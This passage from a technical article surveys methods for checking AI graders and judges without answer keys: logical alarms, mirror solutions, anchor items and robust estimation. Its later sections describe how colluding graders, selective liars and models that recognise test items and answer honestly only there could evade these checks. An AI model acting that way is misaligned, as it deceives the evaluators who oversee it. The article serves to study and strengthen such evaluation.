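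In 2025, Corrada-Emmanuel extended the alarm to three labels and tested it on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people and models compare two chatbots' answers to the same question. A grader can prefer the first answer, prefer the second or call a tie. The test used 25 comparisons and two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors. The evaluator has to try all 351 ways to divide 25 items among three labels.

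The authors preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any requirement above 46% on all three labels would set off the alarm. The totals don't support that figure, because both graders could do much better under the following division.

| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
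| Items in the imagined key | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Most the authors can have right | 5 (83%) | 10 (67%) | 4 (100%) |
| Most GPT-4 can have right | 4 (67%) | 15 (100%) | 3 (75%) |

Each grader can reach all three of its maximums at once. The authors' six surplus ties would fall on one item where the first answer is better and five where the second is better. GPT-4's three surplus votes for the second answer would fall on two items where the first answer is better and one where the two answers tie.

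No division of the 25 items lets both graders exceed two-thirds. For both to do so, the key could contain at most 5 items where the first answer is better, 14 where the second is better and 4 ties, which leaves two items without a label. The totals therefore set off the alarm only if the requirement is above two-thirds.

Corrada-Emmanuel also has a key for these items, made from the votes of human experts. It has 4 first-answer items, 14 second-answer items and 7 ties. According to the published list of individual verdicts, the authors were right on 1, 9 and 4 of these, and GPT-4 on 1, 11 and none. Both graders were therefore right on only a quarter of the first-answer items, and GPT-4 missed every tie. An alarm with a requirement of 50% would have stayed silent anyway. (The list gives GPT-4 five votes for the first answer and two ties, instead of four and three, but the limit for the totals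 is two-thirds with either set of counts.)

A requirement on one label alone can never set off the alarm. For example, if the key had only a few items where the first answer is better, both graders could be right on all of them. The alarm works because a key that makes the requirement easy to meet for one label has to put more items under the others.

### Adding pairs of verdicts

The procedure so far uses each grader's totals and ignores which items the graders disagreed on. Two graders with the same totals could have given opposite verdicts on every item. Corrada-Emmanuel adds equations for pairs of verdicts, using counts of how often one grader passed an item that the other failed. An imagined key must now fit these counts as well as the totals.

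In the MT-Bench list, this lowers the limit from 66.7% to 62.5%. Suppose the requirement is 65%. With the totals in the list, the key must then have exactly 7 first-answer items, 15 second-answer items and 3 ties, because no label can have more than that. Each grader voted for the first answer five times, and all five votes must be correct to reach 65% of the seven first-answer items. But GPT-4 cast one of its five on an item where the authors preferred the second answer, so the authors must be wrong on that item. They can then be right on at most 9 of the 15 second-answer items, instead of the 10 that the totals alone would allow, and 9 of 15 is 60%, short of the requirement.

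For two graders and two labels, the improvement has a simple form. Let D₁ be the number of items that only the first grader passes and D₂ the number that only the second passes. Suppose an imagined key passes u of the D₁ items. The second grader is wrong on those u items, which all deserve to pass, so u can be at most (1 − x)G. The first grader is wrong on the remaining D₁ − u, which all deserve to fail, so their number can be at most (1 − x)(N − G). Adding the two limits gives

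D₁ ≤ (1 − x)N,

and the same holds for D₂. Apart from rounding, these two conditions are also sufficient. A suitable key passes the same share of each kind of disputed item as of the items on which the graders agree.

The alarm based on totals depends on the difference between D₁ and D₂, whereas the one based on pairs depends on the larger of the two. When nearly all disagreements go the same way, the pairs add almost no information to the totals. For example, Mistral Large accepted 208 answers that GPT-4 Turbo rejected, and rejected only one that GPT-4 Turbo accepted. When disagreements go both ways, they cancel in the totals, so only the pairs show them.

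Keeping each grader's verdicts separate also helps in Chen and colleagues' approach. For three language models that labelled toxic text, they found that doing so roughly halved the range of possible prevalences compared with counting how many models voted each way.

Listing every evaluation that fits the joint counts quickly becomes impractical. Corrada-Emmanuel instead treats the alarm as a linear programming problem, using a standard solver to check whether any set of counts satisfies all the equations and limits. NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer* reports that this takes less than a second. It also warns that the software is for research and education and shouldn't be used as the only safeguard.

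### Why joint inversion is silent

If the alarm checks an answer key, it must also check the key with every label reversed, because both are consistent with the same verdicts. As in the mirror solution, a grader with accuracies of x and y on the two labels under the original key has accuracies of 1 − y and 1 − x under the reversed one. The set of feasible evaluations therefore always contains the mirror image of each of its members, however many graders there are and however much detail about their joint verdicts the evaluator uses.

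Suppose every grader in a group inverts its verdicts, so each is right on only 10% of the items with each label. Under the reversed key, each is right on 90%. That key meets any accuracy requirement up to 90%, so the alarm does not go off. This can happen even if the graders differ in accuracy or make correlated errors, and grading more items would not help.

If the requirement is the same for both labels, inverting all the graders' verdicts never changes whether the alarm goes off. If the original verdicts meet the requirement under some answer key, the inverted verdicts meet it under the same key with its labels reversed. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* acknowledges that this inversion is undetectable, and recommends panels large enough that a few graders are more likely to fail than all of them at once. That advice is less useful when the graders are copies of one language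 model, because they are likely to share any fault.

Knowing the prevalence, the share of items that deserve to pass, can rule out the reversed key. Suppose 600 of 1,000 items deserve to pass, and three graders know every answer but invert it, so that each passes 400 items. If the evaluator knows that the prevalence is between 55% and 65%, the reversed key is ruled out because it passes only 40%. The most favourable remaining key passes 550 items, of which each grader can have passed at most 400, or 73%. Requiring graders to pass at least 80% of the items that deserve it would therefore set off the alarm, but requiring 50% would not. As with three independent graders, knowing the prevalence doesn't help if half the items deserve to pass.

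### A mixed group

The alarm can detect inversion when only some of the graders invert their verdicts. Suppose 500 of 1,000 items deserve to pass. Three honest graders each judge 90% of the passing items and 90% of the failing items correctly. Two others judge equally well but report the opposite of their verdicts, so their reports are correct for only 10% of each group. All five graders make their errors of judgment independently.

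Each of the five graders passes 500 items, so the totals are equal and the alarm based on totals does not go off at any requirement. For an honest grader and an inverting one, D₁ and D₂ are both 410, which rules out any requirement above 59%. For two honest graders or two inverting ones, D₁ and D₂ are both 90, which allows requirements up to 91%. With the requirement at 70%, the pairwise alarm goes off for the six mixed pairs but not for the other four.

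The evaluator can sort the graders into a group of three and a group of two, but the reversed answer key fits their verdicts equally well, so the verdicts don't show which group is honest. Trusting the larger group would require assuming that most graders beat chance, an assumption the alarm was meant to avoid.

No version of this alarm can identify which grader is wrong. The verdicts are always consistent with any one grader being perfect, because the correct answers could match that grader's verdicts exactly. In the arithmetic example, the alarm would have been the same if GPT-4 Turbo had made no mistakes and Mistral Large had made 207 or more, or the other way round.

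NTQR suggests that with three graders, the alarm will go off as long as one of them is behaving correctly. This is not always true of the version based on totals. If half the items deserve to pass, one perfect grader and two perfectly inverting ones all pass the same number of items, so the alarm does not go off. The version based on pairs would go off in that case for any requirement above 50%, but it might not with less skilful graders. If the honest and inverting graders in the mixed group had private accuracies of 70% instead of 90%, D₁ and D₂ for a mixed pair would each be 290, and the alarm would not go off at a requirement of 70%.

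### Where false alarms are impossible

If an answer key exists and every grader meets the requirement on it, the alarm cannot go off, because that key is one of the possibilities the evaluator tries. This guarantee holds for any number of items and any pattern of shared mistakes. None of the statistical methods has this guarantee, because their assumptions may fail without the evaluator knowing.

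The guarantee covers a grader's accuracy on the current test, not its general ability. A grader with a long-run accuracy of 80% will score below 70% on about one in nine 25-item tests. An alarm on such a test would be correct, but the grader might do well on the next one.

The alarm also assumes that every item has a correct verdict. Some comparisons of chatbot answers may not have one, so a badly posed question could trigger the alarm just as a bad grader would. Corrada-Emmanuel applies the same argument to the human experts who supply answer keys. In MT-Bench these experts agree about 80% of the time, and Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that anyone who builds a key from disagreeing experts should report the accuracy that their disagreements allow.

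The highest accuracy consistent with two experts' disagreements is a useful limit on how accurate they could be, but it doesn't show how accurate they are. If they disagree on 20% of pass/fail items, with half the disagreements in each direction, both could be right on 90% of the items that should pass and 90% of those that should fail. Both could also be far worse. Two experts who copied each other would get the highest possible limit, 100%.

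Graders who coordinate can avoid setting off the alarm. If they all give identical verdicts, those verdicts form a possible answer key on which every grader is perfect, so the alarm stays silent whatever accuracy it requires. This is true whether the graders are honest and correct, share a mistake, or collude to follow a target unrelated to the truth. A coalition that lies about five items in a thousand doesn't set it off either, because agreement on the other 995 leaves many possible keys that meet the requirement. The strongly correlated errors that Kohli found among language models have a similar effect, since judges that make the same mistakes disagree less often.

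### Contradictions within one grader

Evaluators can find some shared mistakes if they choose the items carefully. Gorbett and colleagues gave language models pairs of opposite claims, which provide a second kind of logical check. This check can identify which grader is wrong, because a grader that accepts both claims has contradicted itself. If two graders both accept both claims, they agree with each other but must have accepted the same false claim.

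Gorbett and colleagues call the share of pairs on which this happens the consistency floor. Suppose two graders both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those pairs they also both accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, which proves at least six shared mistakes but misses the other four. No higher minimum is possible without labels or further assumptions, because some assignment of true and false to the claims always makes the floor exactly right.

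After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false, and the floor could certify without labels that at least 11% were false. With the same correction, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of shared mistakes in text answers and 5% to 77% of those in verdicts read by probes.

The floor is least useful for graders that answer consistently. A grader trained to accept exactly one claim in each pair never contradicts itself, so its floor is zero even if every verdict is wrong.

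## Choosing the right solution with a few checked answers

Correct verdicts for a handful of items are usually enough to distinguish the true solution from its mirror, which no alarm based on disagreement can do. The two solutions give opposite verdicts on every item, so each checked item, or anchor, counts for one and against the other.

### How many anchors it takes

Suppose the inferred verdicts are 90% right under the true solution and therefore 10% right under the mirror. The evaluator draws five items at random, finds the correct verdict for each and keeps the solution that matches more of them. This goes wrong only if the true solution errs on at least three of the five, which has a probability of

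10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. With nine anchors the risk is about 0.09%. Less accurate verdicts need more anchors.

| Inferred verdicts right under the true solution | Anchors for a risk below 1% | Anchors for a risk below 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 5 | 9 |
| 80% | 13 | 21 |
| 70% | 31 | 55 |
| 60% | about 130 | about 235 |

If a is the accuracy in the first column, the number of anchors needed is roughly proportional to 1/(2a − 1)². It hardly depends on the number of items, so five anchors work as well for a million items as for a thousand. The evaluator can also estimate a before checking any answers, because the fitted model assigns its verdicts the same confidence under both solutions.

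For graders A, B and C in the thousand-item example, a is 86.1%. When B and C inverted their verdicts, both tie-breaking rules led to the mirror solution. Using five random anchors would give a 97.8% chance of selecting the true solution, and using nine would give a 99.6% chance. Selecting the true solution instead of the mirror reduces the number of wrong decisions from 861 to 139.

Once the checked answers show that graders are consistently wrong, the evaluator can reverse their verdicts and use them. If three graders independently give the wrong verdict on 90% of items, believing them would badly mislead the evaluator, but reversing their majority verdict gives the right one on 97% of items.

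The anchors don't have to be perfect. If the trusted check is wrong 10% of the time, verdicts that are 90% right will match it on 82% of anchors, and the risk of choosing the wrong solution with five anchors rises from 0.9% to about 4.4%.

A bigger danger is that neither solution is any good. If a cartel coordinates on a target unrelated to the truth, both solutions can be right on only half the items. Five anchors will still match one solution better than the other, because five is odd. To guard against this, the evaluator could check 20 items and accept a solution only if it matches at least 15. A solution that is 90% right passes this test 99% of the time. If the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, one of the two solutions still passes about 4% of the time.

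### Measuring accuracy takes far more labels

An evaluator can choose between two opposite solutions by settling one yes-or-no question, which takes much less checking than measuring accuracy precisely. If an AI model's answers are right about 90% of the time, the evaluator has to check about 860 of them to estimate that rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence.

An AI judge can reduce this number, but not by much. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studies methods that use a few checked answers to correct a large number of AI verdicts. Suppose a judge passes 82% of a large set of answers. On 100 answers that people have also marked, it passes 84 and the people pass 91. The evaluator adds the seven-point difference to 82% and reports 89%. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

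The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. If P is the share of answers that deserve to pass, R the share that the judge passes and J the judge's informedness, then

ρ² = P(1−P) J² / (R(1−R)).

Even with unlimited judge verdicts, each checked answer is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) checked answers without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better if it treats the judge as a black box and draws the checked answers at random. Because the formula squares ρ, a judge that inverts its verdicts saves exactly as many checked answers as an honest one.

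Their main theorem shows that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of checked answers needed. For example, if the model and the judge are each right 90% of the time, then per thousand questions the model gives 100 wrong answers and the judge makes 100 marking mistakes. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, ρ² is 0.39 and the evaluator needs about 530 checked answers instead of 860.

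In tests with leading models of 2024, the possible gain usually stayed below a factor of two, even when the judge was the better model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gain from pass/fail verdicts exceeded that limit only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama2-7b. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. The limit rises when judging is easier than answering, from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model.

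Dorner and colleagues also show that an honest judge can reverse a ranking by itself. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Two better models, with overall accuracies of 85% and 95%, are right wherever the judge is right. The weaker one agrees with the judge on 95% of questions: the 80% that both get right and the 15% that both get wrong. The stronger one agrees on only 85%, so the judge ranks it lower. The judge passes 84% of the stronger model's right answers and all of its wrong ones, so its informedness on that model is −0.16, which is below chance even though it doesn't invert its verdicts.

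### Judges whose errors have limits

Much of the difficulty comes from having to learn the judge's error rates from the same few labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to reduce it by keeping those rates within set limits. Their method estimates three values: the share of a model's responses that are failures, the share of failures that the judge flags, and the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. It chooses the values that best explain a small set of responses marked by both people and the judge, together with a much larger set marked only by the judge.

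The limits come from the human labels. If people found ten failures and the judge flagged eight of them, the method would allow a detection rate between about 60% and 88%. Under a simple prior, the true rate has a 75% probability of falling in that range. More human labels make the range narrower. The procedure does not require the judge to do better than chance, so the human labels also determine whether to reverse its verdicts.

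The same judge as before is 90% accurate on both kinds of response. With 10,000 further judge verdicts and a true failure rate of 10%, the formulas of Shen and colleagues make 100 human labels worth about 163 if the evaluator knows nothing about the judge beyond these data. If the evaluator somehow knew both error rates exactly, the 100 labels would be worth about 4,000.

Relying on wrong rates can bias the estimate, however. If the judge flags 10% of acceptable responses but the evaluator is sure the figure is 8%, the estimated failure rate settles near 12% instead of the true 10%, and more verdicts do not correct this bias. Errors in the assumed false-alarm rate matter most when failures are rare, because nearly all responses are then acceptable.

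The actual gains are much closer to the case where the evaluator knows nothing more. On two tasks, one with toxic comments and one with unsafe chatbot responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other ways of combining the same labels, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. Both did best when human labels were scarce.

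### Ranking models with no checked answers

An evaluator who only wants to know which AI model is best may not need to know the judge's accuracy. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) ask when a judge's marks determine the ranking without correct marks for any answer.

With pass/fail marks, one judge can be enough. Suppose it has the same two accuracies on every model's answers. If y is its accuracy on bad answers and P is the share of a model's answers that are good, the judge passes a share of

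(1 − y) + J × P.

If J is positive, the pass rate rises with P, so ranking the models by pass rate gives the right order, however weak the judge is. If J is negative, the order is exactly reversed. Vossler and colleagues therefore assume that the judge does not flip the labels. An evaluator could test that assumption with a few checked answers, but would need more of them if the judge is weak.

The requirement that a judge be equally accurate on every model is harder to meet. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models resembling themselves, and judges that do this fail the requirement. Judges that protect a particular agent also fail it. Vossler and colleagues relax the requirement slightly by letting a judge treat its own answers differently, but they then need at least two judges and four models.

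With three or more possible marks, even unlimited data may not determine the ranking. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers from each of two models on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good).

| | Marked 1 | Marked 2 | Marked 3 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model X | 26 | 22 | 52 | 2.26 |
| Model Y | 22 | 50 | 28 | 2.06 |

If the judge is perfect, X is better. But the same table could come from a judge that gives every poor answer a 1, usually overrates middling answers and usually underrates good ones. Suppose it gives middling answers a 3 in 80% of cases, a 2 in 10% and a 1 in 10%, and gives good answers a 2 in 80% of cases and a 3 in 20%. The table would then result if X had 20 poor, 60 middling and 20 good answers, and Y had 20 poor, 20 middling and 60 good ones. Y would be better, with a true average of 2.4 against 2.0 for X. Both judges satisfy the paper's condition that better answers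 are no more likely than worse ones to get the lowest mark.

Vossler and colleagues respond by stating their assumptions about the judge as probabilities and testing how changing them affects the ranking. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also combines human and AI judgments without checked answers. It shows an AI judge the same two responses in both orders, to separate a preference for the better response from a preference for whichever comes first. This cannot reveal a judge that prefers the worse response in both orders, because that judge has no bias towards either position. For human raters, the method assumes that they are more likely to be right than wrong because they have passed some training or screening. A few checked answers could replace this assumption, which is another way of breaking the tie.

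### When most graders are dishonest

Anchors can do more than choose between two mirror solutions. With enough of them, the evaluator no longer needs an honest majority.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* models a crowd in which a fraction α of the raters is reliable and the rest may collude in any way, knowing fully how the reliable raters behave. The evaluator wants to find the best fraction β of the items and rates a few items personally. Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are better, so they form a cluster containing a fraction α of the crowd. At most 1/α separate clusters can be that large. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, the evaluator has at most five such clusters to compare with the personal ratings.

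In practice, each rater sees few items, and two raters may have none in common. The algorithm therefore estimates each rater's full list of top items by assuming that many of the lists are alike. It then averages the lists that best match the evaluator's own ratings. Each list has a fixed maximum length, so a spammer who gives half of all items the top rating has no more influence than a rater who praises only a few.

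With 99% probability, the chosen items are on average at most ε worse than the true best ones, on a quality scale from 0 to 1, if the numbers of ratings reach fixed multiples of

1/(β α³ ε⁴) for each rater, and log(1/(αβε)) / (β ε²) for the evaluator.

When there are as many items as raters, neither number grows with the size of the crowd, but neither is small. If α and β are both 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the formulas give 6.25 million ratings per rater and about 2,800 for the evaluator, before constant factors. According to the paper, the first figure is probably higher than necessary. The second is close to the minimum when reliable raters are scarce, and it is far above five because the evaluator now needs precision as well as direction. If the reliable share falls from 20% to 10%, each rater must give eight times as many ratings, but the evaluator only about 13% more.

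*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extends the idea from ratings to estimation in general. A share α of the data comes from the source of interest, and the rest can be anything. When α is one half, the false data can be a shifted copy of the real data. This leaves two possible answers, but a method can still return both. The paper's approach, list-decodable learning, returns a short list of candidates and guarantees that at least one is accurate. It works because false data that resemble the real data do little harm, while false data that would shift the estimate a lot are different enough to form a separate group.

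For example, each grader might report average quality scores for 50 AI models. Suppose the honest reports are scattered around the true scores with a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction. If more than half of the reports are honest, the algorithm can estimate the true scores with an error proportional to σ. If the honest share α is smaller, one candidate on the list has an error of about σ/√α, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The length of the list depends on α, not on the number of reports.

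An evaluator can then use a few items with trusted answers to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model. The number of trusted items required to choose among m candidates is proportional to log m. Suppose one candidate answer key is right on 90% of items and each of the others is unrelated to the truth and right on half. By a standard probability bound, 21 randomly chosen trusted items are enough to keep the risk of a wrong choice below 1% when there are two candidates, 31 when there are ten and 42 when there are a hundred. Choosing between two mirror solutions takes only five trusted items because the solutions disagree on every item. Two unrelated keys agree on half the items, and those items don't help an evaluator choose between them.

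### When anchors are easier than the rest

All these calculations assume that the anchors are a random sample of the items, which they aren't if the evaluator can check only easy items. Suppose a panel marks 300 easy items and 700 hard ones, and its verdicts are right on 90% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones, so that 59% of all its verdicts are wrong. There is still a 99% chance that five anchors drawn from the easy items would support taking the verdicts at face value, and more easy anchors would only make the evaluator more confident.

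*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers working with Anthropic, tested ways to get true answers out of language models for questions that people could not mark. To see how well easy labels carry over to harder tasks, the researchers trained a probe of the model's internal activity on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder tasks. Other methods used no labels and looked for a pattern in the model's activity that separates a statement from its contradiction.

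An unsupervised probe of this kind has the same ambiguity as a panel of graders, because nothing in the pattern shows which end means "true". For each probe, Canavan and colleagues chose the direction that scored better against the correct labels. An evaluator would need a few checked answers to make the same choice.

Other features of the text often distorted the methods' labels. Mentioning in a mathematics prompt that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points. In a test with political statements, the task was to judge whether each statement was factually correct. The labels from almost every method, including the probe trained on number comparisons, matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Checking answers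 to number comparisons could not have revealed this problem, because those comparisons have no political leaning.

Easy labels did better at finding malicious computer commands. The measure was how often a method ranked a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, with 50% expected by chance. When at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, as they might be in practice, the probe trained on number comparisons reached 87% with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 67% with one of 8 billion. No other realistic method exceeded 75%. Easy anchors can therefore work well, but an evaluator who has only easy anchors can't tell whether they worked. Canavan and colleagues also combined easy labels with unsupervised methods, which sometimes helped, but not reliably. They warn that such failures may go unnoticed until they do serious damage. Their study did not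 include models that deliberately interfere with the methods.

### Selective liars and recognisable anchors

Random anchors show whether an evaluation has been reversed, but they rarely catch a coalition that lies only on selected items. If it lies on five of 1,000 items, five random anchors will include at least one of those lies about 2.5% of the time. The evaluator would have to check 450 of the 1,000 items for a 95% chance of including one. Checking the items where a wrong pass would do the most harm is more promising, if the evaluator can guess what the coalition wants.

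Anchors can also fail if graders recognise them. Language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Suppose every grader on a panel is a copy of one model, which answers honestly on the anchors it recognises and inverts its verdicts on all other items. Say the panel's inferred verdicts are therefore right on 90% of the recognised anchors and 10% of the other items. If the panel recognises a share r of the anchors, its verdicts match the anchors' correct verdicts at a rate of 0.1 + 0.8r. That rate is above 50% when the panel recognises more than half of the anchors, and the evaluator will then tend to choose the wrong solution. Adding more anchors of the same kind makes that choice more certain.

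The evaluator can prevent this by drawing the anchors from the real workload after the graders have submitted their verdicts. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, the evaluator also rates items only after everyone else, so that adversaries cannot adapt to those ratings. Graders then have no special test items to recognise, but they may still guess which items the evaluator can check and answer honestly on those. To rule that out, the evaluator must be able to check any item drawn, including the hardest. Five or nine items may be enough to choose the direction, so experts can spend days checking each one. But if an item proves too hard to check and the evaluator replaces it with an easier one, the sample is no longer random.
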